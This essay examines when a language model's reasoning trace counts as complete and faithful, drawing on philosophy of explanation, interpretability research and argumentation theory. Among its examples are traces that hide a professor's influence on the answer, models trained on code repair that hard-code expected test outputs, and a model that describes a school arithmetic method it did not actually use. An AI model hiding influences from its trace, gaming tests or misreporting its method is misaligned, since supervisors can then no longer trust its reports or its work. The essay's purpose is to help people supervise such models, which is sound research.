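The spoon trace isn't sufficient, as the researchers could point out, because it leaves 0.954 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1, about whether the answer is steel. But the problem remains if we change 0.55 and 0.70 in the table to 0.95 and 0.98. The uncertainty then falls to about 0.22 bits and the information from the remark to 0.005 bits. The trace is also necessary, because replacing it would reduce the probability of steel from 0.98 to 0.30. It now does well on all three requirements but still doesn't mention the professor.

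A better reply is that the measure is meant to detect shortcuts, where the prompt influences the answer without going through the trace. A remark that affects the answer through the sentences about cookware takes no shortcut, and a monitor can read the sentences that drove the answer. Detecting shortcuts seems a reasonable aim, but the paper also describes completeness as capturing all the information in the prompt that is relevant to the answer. The spoon trace captures the remark's effect but not its content, so a supervisor can't learn from it whether the model defers to professors.

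They could also reply that, in practice, discouraging shortcuts leads models to disclose more. In one experiment, they trained a small model on arithmetic questions that included the line "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. They tried several changes to the training, including one that lets only the trace's tokens directly shape the weight updates. With each change, the model mentioned the guess much more often.

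However, a trace counted as "mentioning" the guess here if it merely contained the guessed number. By that standard, the spoon trace would count as mentioning the professor's opinion, because it contains the word "steel".

An experiment in which models were trained to repair faulty programs is more convincing. The models learned to pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, while their success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary training, their traces were about empty inputs and other routine bugs. After most of the modified forms of training, the models still cheated, but their traces much more often contained the table of hard-coded outputs, which a supervisor who can read code would recognise.

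So the measure is useful for finding influences that bypass a trace. To judge whether a trace is complete, we must also ask whether the model would have written the same trace without a given feature of the prompt. In the spoon case it would not have, so the professor's line made a difference that the trace should report, even if the line adds little once the trace is known.

### Steps that do no work

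A trace can also include things that made no difference. Salmon tells of a man who stands moaning on a New York street corner to keep wild tigers away. When a passer-by objects that there are no tigers there, he takes this as proof that the moaning works. Similarly, the sentence "Metals conduct heat well" might appear in the trace but have had no effect on the model's answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked for such steps by corrupting them. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, and changed one step, for example by altering a number or asserting a wrong option. They then cut off everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model went on to a wrong answer, they counted the error as having carried through. These are the rates for three models on school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions in many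 subjects (MMLU) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH):

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BBH | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors led to wrong answers more often on tasks that were harder for the model. Differences in the kind of error don't fully explain this. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in difficult arithmetic problems from BBH, Gemma gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the same kind of change on GSM8K. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for questions on global facts. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on a reasoning model's outputs, was much less likely to follow a bad step on MMLU or BBH.

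The rate for BBH is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that errors had carried through in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the tasks stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K. The models are also small, so the difficulty at which steps start to matter may be quite different for the best current models.

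Jia and Mu call the steps that models can ignore "decorative". That may be too strong, for the reason the prince's throw illustrates. When a model recovers from a corrupted step, the original step may have done nothing, or it may have done its job, with a backup available because the model could work out the same number again from the question. Sometimes the model explicitly identified the error and corrected it, so it was evidently reading the steps. Jia and Mu acknowledge that a trace with no influence on the answer may still describe the model's internal computation correctly.

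The findings still matter for supervision. On an easy question, a mistake in the trace is poor evidence that the answer is wrong, and the model may not have used the steps even if they are all correct. On a hard question, a supervisor can learn more from the steps, but a monitor has to catch a bad step before the model builds on it.

### Predicting behaviour from a trace

Corrupting steps one at a time takes many runs and doesn't show whether the trace has left something out. Another approach is to give someone the trace, change the question and ask them to predict the model's new answer. This is a practical form of the what-if test, because a trace that reports what made the difference should help a reader predict what would happen if things were different.

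Suppose a reader uses the spoon trace to predict the model's answers to three altered prompts. If we replace steel with glass and remove the professor's line, the trace suggests silver, the only metal left, which is probably right. If we remove only the professor's line, the trace still suggests steel, but the model will usually answer silver. If we change the professor's line to favour plastic, the trace again suggests steel, but a model that defers to experts will probably answer plastic.

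This test is harder than the one Zaman and Srivastava suggest, in which an observer uses the trace to reproduce the model's answer to the same prompt. The spoon trace easily passes their test because it ends with the answer.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that judging a model on one response at a time hides many of its failures. An answer that defers to the user's opinion can look sensible until we see that the model answers differently when the user holds another opinion. They propose scoring models on how their responses to related prompts fit together. They treat faithful traces as one case, since a model's description of itself should match its behaviour on other inputs. Developers can also train for faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that rewards a model for traces that help a simulator predict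 its behaviour on altered prompts.

A reader may make good predictions without the trace. Anyone who knows that language models tend to defer to experts could guess that the professor's line mattered. Researchers therefore need to compare predictions made with and without the trace, and credit the trace only with the improvement.

A model can also become consistent by changing its behaviour instead of its description. Pres and colleagues want to use consistency to change both. If a model claims to ignore professors and training makes the claim true, the change is welcome, but it doesn't mean the earlier traces were accurate. A model could also become perfectly predictable by always answering "steel" and saying that it does. To rule out such trivial solutions, Pres and colleagues would also keep rewarding models for good answers.

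The result also depends on which altered prompts the researchers choose. "I go along with professors" and "I favour any option that the prompt mentions twice" lead to the same prediction when a professor recommends plastic. But if the line is changed to "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is not steel", a model that defers to professors should move away from steel, while one that favours repeated options should move towards it.

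## How much of the low-level computation must a trace describe?

"I go along with professors" and "I favour any option that the prompt mentions twice" are both very coarse descriptions of what goes on inside a model. At the lowest level, the model does arithmetic, about 70 trillion operations for a 500-token trace from a model with 70 billion weights. No trace could include them all. But the broad pattern of some of them does affect the answer, so we need to know how coarsely a trace can describe it.

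### Earlier events and working parts

We can explain what a system does by earlier events or by how its parts work. The first is causal explanation, which Siegel and Craver (2023) call etiological in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, and the second is constitutive explanation. They use the example of the kidney, which controls how concentrated the blood is. A biologist can explain this causally, by the kidney's growth in the embryo or its evolution by natural selection, or constitutively, by describing the kidney's parts and how they work together to control the concentration of salts.

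People can confuse explaining an event with explaining a general pattern, because the same statement may do one but not the other. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p and volume V of a gas to its temperature T (n is the amount of gas and R is a constant). The law, together with the heat from the hair dryer, helps explain why the balloon popped. But if someone asks why gases expand when we heat them, the law only restates in symbols the fact they want explained. The answer has to mention molecules, which move faster and hit the rubber harder as the gas gets hotter.

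The generalization "the model goes along with professors" is like the gas law. Together with the professor's line, it helps explain why the model answered steel. It can't explain why a professor's opinion sways the model, because it only restates that fact. To explain the influence itself, we would have to know which activations represent the professor and what later layers do with them.

The steps in a trace are events that happen before the answer, and a step such as "Steel is a metal" can affect the answer much as the hair dryer affected the balloon. Someone who asks why the model answered "steel" wants a causal explanation, and a good one doesn't have to mention layers or activations.

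That doesn't settle the question, because the network also does important computation between one written step and the next. Models can now do far more of this than they used to, as GPT-6 Astra's results on problems without written steps suggest. The more a model computes between steps, the less its written steps explain. Traces also contain claims about this unwritten computation. For example, if a trace includes "I compared all four materials" but not the comparison itself, the claim is about what the network did, and we need a standard for judging it.

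The what-if test for causes doesn't apply directly to parts, because a part and its whole are not separate events and so neither causes the other. Lewis pointed out, for example, that saying a sentence does not cause the saying of its first half. In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, Krickel, de Bruin and Douw describe a test that Craver designed for parts. A component's activity is relevant to a system's behaviour if it takes place within that behaviour and if we can change each by changing the other.

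Siegel and Craver warn that such experiments can mislead. If surgeons remove a region of the brain and the patient can no longer complete a memory from a partial cue, the cause may be swelling in the tissue next to it. A region may be active whenever people remember something only because it receives signals from the region that retrieves the memory. Researchers who switch off part of a network have a similar problem. If the model then stops answering "steel", that part may have represented the professor, or its absence may have put later layers into a state that never normally occurs.

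### Is more detail always better?

Mechanists think we explain a system's behaviour by describing its mechanism. Critics say they must therefore think more detail is always better, although scientists constantly leave details out and their explanations don't seem worse as a result. Some mechanists have invited this criticism. Darren Bradley, in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, quotes Lindley Darden's warning that vague terms can hide gaps and "give the illusion that the explanation is complete".

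Craver denies holding this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. He may concede too much here, because his reply suggests that the complete explanation would still be the best one if we had time to read it.

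In 2020, Craver and David Kaplan gave a better reply, arguing that only relevant details improve an explanation and that a contrast determines which details are relevant. Krickel and colleagues illustrate this with a nerve cell whose electrical signal peaks at 30 millivolts. If we ask why it peaks there rather than higher, the explanation needs only the features that account for this difference. The contrast picks out relevant parts in much the same way that Lipton's foil picks out relevant earlier events. If we ask why the model answered steel rather than silver, we can ignore operations that would be the same for either answer, such as those that handle the question's grammar.

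Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel accepted the idea in 2021 but thought it needed changes. Craver and Kaplan hold that the mechanism itself, a thing in the world, explains the behaviour. But the cell simply peaks at 30 millivolts, and the contrast "rather than higher" is part of someone's description of it. Kohár and Krickel concluded that if relevance depends on contrasts, explanations must be descriptions. Reasoning traces already are descriptions, so they meet this requirement.

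They also thought that Craver and Kaplan had not made clear how to find the details that are relevant to a contrast. Their own procedure has four steps, here applied to the nerve cell:

1. Identify the parts, activities and organisation that make up the actual signal.
2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce a peak above 30 millivolts.
3. Choose the one that is most similar to the actual mechanism.
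4. List the differences between these two, and keep only those that separate the actual mechanism from every mechanism in step 2.

The last step removes accidental differences. A cell that peaks at 35 millivolts may differ from ours in ways that are unrelated to higher peaks in general.

The result can be quite abstract. For example, one hypothesis about why a signal passes between two groups of nerve cells, rather than failing to pass, is that the groups are synchronised. This hypothesis leaves out the number of cells and the length of their fibres. Krickel and colleagues also discuss why some people with Alzheimer's disease have cognitive deficits and others do not. The proposed explanation is that the disease has done more damage to the hubs, the brain regions with the most connections, in people with deficits. Listing every connection in every patient's brain would not improve this explanation,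 because the patients with deficits share the damage to hubs but not the particular connections.

Step 2 is hard to apply to the spoon case because a model could arrive at silver in many ways. It might give the professor's line no weight, or give it some weight but less than information about conductivity. These mechanisms may have nothing in common except that they produce silver rather than steel, which only restates the contrast. We can avoid this by limiting step 2 to what the same model does with the question without the professor's line. The procedure then picks out the changes inside the network that the line caused and that led to a different answer.

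Even that could be a long list, so we also need to know how low a level to describe. Kohár and Krickel would stop at the point where an intervention could produce the behaviour with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues add that this may depend on practical matters such as the available tools. For someone using a language model, the easiest place to intervene is the prompt, since anyone can add or delete a line. But a developer who wants to make the model less deferential on every prompt may have to look for a pattern of activations.

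### Saying more by specifying less

Bradley doesn't think we need a special rule in favour of omitting details. He argues that more information always makes an explanation better, and that we can sometimes add information by leaving a detail out. This sounds contradictory, but it follows from how conditionals work. He divides an explanation into a basis, which states what happened, and a link, which is a statement of the form "if A, then B". Here is his explanation of why an orchestra's conductor was annoyed:

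- **Basis:** Bob coughed.
- **Link:** If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed.

The link would be less informative if it began "If Bob coughs", because it would cover only Bob. The basis would be less informative if it were "Someone coughed". So we should remove details from the "if" part of the link and keep them in the basis.

Now compare two links that a model could include in the spoon trace:

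- "If a Stanford professor's remark supports an option, I become more likely to choose it."
- "If any expert's remark supports an option, I become more likely to choose it."

If Stanford professors are experts, the sentence about any expert implies the one about Stanford professors, but not the other way around. The broader sentence has less detail, but a supervisor can use it to predict what the model will do when the prompt quotes a metallurgist or a chef. It is also riskier, because it is false if the model ignores chefs. A model should therefore use the broader link only if it is true. The basis should still mention a Stanford professor, since that is who the prompt quoted.

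Putnam's square peg works the same way. Its opposite corners are √2 (about 1.41) inches apart, so it is too wide for the hole. The link from "one-inch square peg" to "won't fit" covers every rigid peg of that size and shape, whether oak or steel. If we replaced "one-inch square peg" with the positions of all the molecules in one peg, the link would cover only that arrangement. Similarly, a link that began with every activation in one run would be almost useless for predicting any other run.

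Bradley thinks every true detail improves the basis. If he is right, the full record of the arithmetic would make an excellent one. But we also need to connect the basis with the link, as his own examples show. A pigeon pecks at a scarlet card because it pecks at anything red, and to connect the two we need to add that scarlet is a shade of red. If our basis is a list of activations and our link is about experts, we may be unable to connect them, as Páez warned. Until we can, more activations won't help us explain the answer.

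Bradley also distinguishes between omitting details and describing something only by its effects. "Substances in the cyano group cause death" is more informative than "cyanide causes death", because it covers more substances. But "poisons cause death" tells us very little if "poison" just means something that harms living things. Similarly, a trace could contain the sentence "My decision process settled on steel", which would be true whatever the network had done to reach that choice. The sentence therefore contains no information about the network's operations, though it may look like an outline of them.

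### What makes an account of a network true?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes four conditions for an explanation in this field, and their *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) summarises each one. The examples about spoons are new.

| Condition | What it requires | A sentence that would fail it |
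|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation is about the network, and not about how the program draws tokens | "The random draw was 0.42." |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the model | "I looked up silver in my table of conductivities," if the model has no such table |
| Causal-mechanistic | It follows a continuous chain of causes, step by step, instead of citing a correlation or general law | "Models like me usually agree with professors." |
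| Falsifiable | It leads to predictions that someone can test | "My decision process settled on steel." |

These conditions are for researchers' explanations, and it would be unreasonable to apply all of them to traces. A trace could reasonably mention the random draw, if the model could know about it. A continuous chain of causes would need a link for every layer and every token. But the ontic and falsifiable conditions are sensible for any claim a trace makes about the network.

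Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it leads to the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if it also matches the steps inside. Suppose an explanation E implies that the activations at layer i should be sᵢ, and the model's actual activations there are xᵢ. Then E is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that

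sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i.

A student who multiplies on paper and another who uses a calculator may always get the same answers. An account of the first student's method would be behaviourally faithful to the second, but not explanatorily faithful.

A sentence such as "Steel is a metal" doesn't imply any particular activations, so this definition is too exact for most traces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a looser standard, based on the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of description: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. They place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm. By this standard, a trace can leave out the matrix multiplications and still be faithful, but it is unfaithful if it describes the wrong algorithm, even if the model's answers are always right.

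It is hard to establish which algorithm a network uses, or to show that an account of it includes everything relevant. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, notes that mechanists ask for all the relevant features of a mechanism but don't say how to show that none is missing. He proposes using mathematical simulations to check whether the known features are sufficient. Researchers can run a similar check on a small network by removing everything except the parts in their explanation and running what remains.

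Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a great many explanations can pass tests of this kind. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

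The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. Then they tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

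They also tried starting from the algorithm. They took two ways of computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps of each. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even interventions on the network didn't reveal which algorithm it was using.

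The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started from algorithms. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. But they found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, up to about four. Language models are far larger than these networks and do many more tasks, so it is hard to predict how serious the problem is for them.

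Some of these explanations may not conflict. If two circuits can each compute XOR alone, the full network may contain both, with one as a backup for the other. Explanations that attribute different algorithms to the same neurons are harder to reconcile. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention, for example, two published explanations that propose incompatible mechanisms for how the same model performs the same task. They believe that every network has one ideal explanation, consisting of the structure it has learned. Even if they are right, existing tests can't always identify that explanation.

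A reasonable response is to require only claims that all the well-supported explanations share in a trace. In the XOR network, the output depends on both inputs in every explanation, but the intermediate steps differ. A trace could therefore safely include "The answer is 1 because exactly one input is 1", but not "I first checked whether both inputs were 1", because nobody could tell whether the second claim was true.

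### Did the model carry the one?

In a study published in 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku internally performs tasks such as adding 36 and 59. They found that the model used two routes in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. Suppose the approximate route puts the sum between 88 and 97. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the only possible answer is 95. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

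The model gave this account after it had answered. If it had written the same steps first, they could have been true as a causal explanation, because the 9 in 95 could have depended on the carried one in the text, however the network worked out that 6 + 9 = 15. But the text before the answer contained no carrying, so as a report, the account can only be about what happened inside the network.

Answering "How did you get 95?" with the school method can be defended as a permissible omission if the person wanted a justification. The school method shows that 95 is correct, and the parallel routes would be as out of place in the answer as a description of a child's brain cells. The defence fails if the person wanted to know what the model did, because the answer replaces the model's method with a different one. "I worked it out without writing any steps" would have left out the method without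 replacing it.

Another defence is that the account is an idealisation, which is a deliberate falsehood that makes something easier to understand. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends some explanations of AI systems as idealisations. For example, LIME fits a simple linear equation to a complicated model's behaviour on a limited range of cases, and uses it to find which features mattered most to a decision. Critics call the result a rationalisation, because the equation works differently from the model and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher replies that scientists gain real understanding from models that misrepresent their subject, so an explanation needs neither a similar algorithm nor perfect agreement with the original. The school method does better than LIME in that it agrees with the model whenever the model adds correctly.

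Strevens, whose test for difference-making we used on the spoon case, is stricter. He lets idealisations misrepresent only factors that make no difference to what we want to explain. Physicists who explain Boyle's law can therefore pretend that gas molecules never collide.

By Strevens's rule, whether the school method is a good idealisation depends on the question. If we ask why the model answered 95 rather than 94, the last digits of 36 and 59 explain the difference on either account. But the two methods would go wrong in different ways. Someone who sometimes forgets to carry gets answers that are ten too low, and only in sums that need a carry. If the model's approximate route is slightly off, its answer could be ten too high or ten too low, in any sum. The school method also works for numbers of any length, whereas estimating a sum to within ten presumably gets harder as the numbers grow.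 A supervisor who believed the model used the school method would have the wrong expectations about both its errors and its performance on long numbers.

Fleisher's defence also applies better to LIME than to Claude. LIME derives its equation from the behaviour of the model it is explaining, and its users can know that the equation is an approximation. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own methods of doing it. If so, Claude would probably have described carrying the one whatever its network had done.

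The remaining view is that the account is false. It describes a series of steps, but the network took different ones, so the account has behavioural faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness. There is some room for doubt because the researchers' methods capture only part of the computation, as *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short news item about the study, points out. The work of Méloux and colleagues also suggests that another interpretation of the same activations might fit equally well, perhaps one with something like a carry in it. Still, the evidence we have favours the parallel routes.

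The account seems acceptable as a justification of the answer 95 but false as a report of how the model got there. The mistake does little harm here because anyone can check the sum. Such a mistake would matter more if a model followed the professor's opinion but claimed to have compared the conductivity of four materials.

### When can a trace leave an operation out?

These arguments suggest a criterion. A trace can leave out how the network carried out a step if, given what the trace does include about that step, the missing details would make no difference to the model's answers. This should hold for the prompt in question and for the other prompts that the supervisor is concerned with. In symbols, let H be the description in the trace and L the low-level details. We can omit L if

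P(y | x, H, L) ≈ P(y | x, H)

for every relevant prompt x and answer y. The criterion covers only omissions. If the trace does describe how the network carried out a step, the description has to be true.

The formula means that H screens off L from the answer. We rejected screening off as a reason to omit the professor's line, but we can rely on it here because the two cases differ. The professor's line was an earlier event that led the model to write about metals, and a reader can't recover it from the sentences about metals. The arithmetic is what the model's deference to the professor consists of, not an earlier cause of it, so a trace that mentions the deference has already described the arithmetic in outline.

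In the spoon case, "I gave weight to the professor's opinion because I trust experts" is detailed enough for most purposes, if it is true. It doesn't matter which neurons were involved or in what order the chips did the multiplications. "The professor's line influenced me" is too coarse, because it doesn't distinguish deferring to an expert from favoring options that the prompt repeats, and the two can lead to different answers.

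Supervisors can partly apply this criterion without examining the network's internals, by using the trace to predict the model's answers to altered prompts. If their predictions are as good as those of someone who also has the low-level details, the trace has left out nothing important at that level. Usually nobody has those details, so supervisors have to look instead for systematic errors in their predictions, which suggest that the trace's description is too coarse or wrong.

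The criterion gives no clear answer when the range of relevant prompts is vague. For example, "I added the numbers in my head" is enough if a supervisor cares only about two-digit sums, but not if the model will later have to add ten-digit ones. The supervisor may not know which sums will come up. The answer is also unclear when two descriptions of the network fit every prompt tried so far but imply different outputs on untried ones, because we can't tell whether the difference between them matters.

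The hardest case is an operation that affects the answer but that nobody can describe. Fleisher points out that even if we knew which features of the world each part of a network tracks, those features might seem arbitrary or incomprehensible to us. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. If the conjecture is false for some step, the criterion requires a description that no one could write. At best, the trace could state that the step took place and that its workings are unknown.

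## Which background facts and rules of inference may go unstated?

The spoon trace also leaves out things that anyone could state in a short sentence: what "conduct" means, the rule that takes a reader from metals in general to steel, and the fact that silver conducts heat better than steel. Hardly anyone would object to leaving out the definition or the rule, but the fact about silver seems different. Ordinary arguments may help explain why, because people leave things out of them all the time.

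### Arguments with something missing

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. David Hitchcock (not the Hitchcock who wrote with Woodward) takes an example from Aristotle in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*. To show that Doreius won a contest with a crown as its prize, a speaker need only say that Doreius won at the Olympics. Everybody knows that Olympic winners get crowns, so the audience will add that premise.

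Nearly all real arguments have gaps. When Hitchcock sampled arguments from scholarly books and calls to radio talk shows, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones. Requiring this of every trace would hold models to a stricter standard than scholars apply to each other.

Robert Ennis distinguished three kinds of unstated assumption, and the spoon trace has all of them:

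- A backup supports a stated premise. For example, metals conduct heat well because some of their electrons can move freely.
- A presupposition is something a premise needs in order to make sense. "Metals conduct heat well" means nothing to a reader who doesn't know that heat can pass through a material.
- A gap-filler connects the premises to the conclusion. The trace needs one to get from "Steel is a metal used in cookware" to "So the answer is steel".

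A trace can omit a backup if nobody doubts the premise, and a presupposition if readers understand the words. Gap-fillers need more care. Hitchcock finds them by joining the premise and the conclusion into an "if" sentence, then replacing the term they share with a variable. "If Doreius has won at the Olympics, Doreius has won a crowned contest" becomes "Anyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest", which is true.

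The same method turns the end of the spoon trace into "Any metal used in cookware is the one that gets hot soonest". This can't be right, because if we added a copper spoon, steel and copper would both have to get hot soonest.

We can usually supply an argument's missing assumption in more than one way, as Hitchcock shows with the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol. If the speaker assumes that anything no more dangerous than a legal activity should be legal, we could object that this would legalise driving without a seat belt, since hang gliding is legal and at least as dangerous. It seems fairer to take the speaker to mean only recreational drugs. Hitchcock recommends choosing the most general assumption that is plausible in the context.

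A more charitable reading of the spoon trace, such as "Of these four materials, the one most common in cookware conducts heat best", is also false. Any unstated premise that would make the conclusion follow must be false, because the stated premises are true and the conclusion is not. A supervisor who doesn't know the right answer can instead write down the premise the trace needs and check whether it is true.

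### What the reader can supply

Aristotle's speaker could count on the audience to know about the crowns, and so could leave them out. Philosophers of language call such information common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) contrasts it with information that people merely happen to share. Suppose Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know about the visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them jointly, the visit is common ground, and Fred can ask Barney "Where shall we take her?" without first mentioning it. On one common definition, a fact is common ground between two people if both believe it, both believe that they both believe it, and so on for at least one more level.

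A short explanation can leave a lot to common ground. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she answers that she was just in Rome. Bob can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outdoors. But if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, her answer leaves him as puzzled as before.

The meaning of "conduct" passes this test, because someone who asks which spoon will get hot first almost certainly knows that heat travels through some materials faster than others.

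However, common ground can be false. Suppose the model's training and the reader's schooling both suggest that all metals conduct heat about equally well. A trace that relied on this premise without stating it would look complete to the reader, who would fill in the false premise without noticing. Macagno and Damele (2013), in *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises*, add that people can leave a premise unstated as a deliberate strategy.

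### As much as the purpose requires

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation normally follow certain maxims. Under the two maxims of quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires, but no more. Grice compares this to helping someone mend a car. If the mechanic needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six.

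He was less sure about the maxim against saying too much. Saying too much may only waste time, and another of his maxims, "Be relevant", may already rule it out. But he noted that extra information can mislead, because hearers assume it was given for a reason. If the spoon trace included the sentence "Steel is the second option in the list", readers would reasonably suspect that the order had affected the answer.

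By Grice's standard, the trace should mention silver's conductivity. The user asked which spoon gets hot *soonest*, so the purpose of the exchange requires a comparison.

An audience that knows about the Olympic crowns will use that fact to complete the argument about Doreius, whereas a reader who knows that silver conducts better will use that fact to reject the argument for steel. So the reader's prior knowledge can excuse leaving out a fact that helps an argument, but it is a poor excuse for leaving out a known objection.

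All this assumes the model had the information. If nothing in its training had suggested that silver conducts better than steel, its trace would be wrong about spoons but could still be a complete account of how it reached its answer.

### The spark and the oxygen

We make similar choices when we report causes. If a spark starts a fire in a warehouse, investigators mention the spark and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. John Stuart Mill thought this choice had no philosophical basis. He held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that people single out one of them for reasons that change with the conversation.

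H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, two legal philosophers, argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that we treat whatever is normal in a setting as a mere condition and whatever departs from it as the cause. In a factory where a process gives off sparks and workers keep oxygen away from it, we would call an oxygen leak the cause of a fire. What counts as normal also depends on who is asking. When a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion from eating parsnips, his wife may blame the parsnips because he has the ulcer every day, while his doctor may blame the ulcer because most people can eat parsnips without indigestion.

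"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what is supposed to happen. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser separated the two in a 2008 experiment. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs one. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had, even though both groups regularly took pens.

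In the spoon case, the electricity supply is like the oxygen and the professor's remark is like the spark, since few questions about spoons come with an expert's opinion. But if a service attached an expert's opinion to every question, those opinions would be as ordinary as oxygen. If traces could omit whatever is usual, all of this service's traces could leave out the experts' opinions, however often those opinions misled the model.

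The experiment with the pens suggests a better rule. If the model is supposed to answer from physics, deferring to an expert breaks a norm even when it happens every day. A trace can therefore omit an influence if it is usual, proper, and known to the reader. Whoever is responsible for the system should decide what counts as proper, rather than leaving that to the model.

### Why a trace can't state every rule

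The missing rule of inference raises a different problem, which Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, turned into a comic dialogue in 1895. The Tortoise accepts two statements, A and B, but not the conclusion Z:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they also equal one another.
- (B) In a certain triangle, two of the sides each equal a third line.
- (Z) Those two sides have the same length.

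The Tortoise challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes it down. But the Tortoise still won't accept Z, because he has not yet granted D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants that too, but then requires another statement, E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

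We could do the same with the spoon trace, which moves from "Metals conduct heat well" and "Steel is a metal" to "Steel conducts heat well". We might add "If metals conduct heat well and steel is a metal, then steel conducts heat well", but a reader would need a rule to use that sentence too.

We can stop after one round. A reader who doubts the original step might accept it once we add the "if" sentence, because the argument then depends only on the very simple rule that lets us infer Q from "P" and "if P, then Q". But this rule isn't one of the premises either, so the reader still has to apply something the text doesn't state. The extra sentence also achieves little, because we didn't need it if the original step was valid, and if the step was invalid, the sentence isn't a truth of logic and needs its own support.

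So a trace has to show some of its inferences by making them. Gilbert Ryle thought that when a speaker says "Today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday", "If today is Monday, tomorrow is Tuesday" is the principle they follow, not a premise they have left out. Hitchcock extends this to enthymemes in general. He argues that usually no premise is missing, because when we reason privately, we don't notice ourselves omitting premises, and there is no audience to supply them. On this view, Aristotle's speaker follows the rule that anyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest.

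The spoon trace leaves out more than a rule. Perhaps the model follows the rule "Go with the professor", which the trace needn't state. But a trace can show a rule only if it includes a step that follows the rule. If the trace had included "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is steel, so the answer is steel", a reader could have seen the rule at work. The actual trace omits the remark about the professor, from which this step would start, so the reader sees neither the step nor the rule.

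A written rule would also be weak evidence that the model follows it, because a model could write out a rule of logic perfectly and break it in the next line. A better test would be to give the model many arguments of the same form about different subjects and check which conclusions it draws.

### Gaps in published proofs

Mathematicians have unusually strict standards for arguments, but they still skip steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* contrasts proofs for human readers, which leave out many obvious steps, with proofs in Lean, a language that requires every step so that a computer can check the argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that someone, or more often a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Even then, the computer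 applies the basic rules rather than treating them as premises, which stops Carroll's regress just as it does in ordinary arguments.

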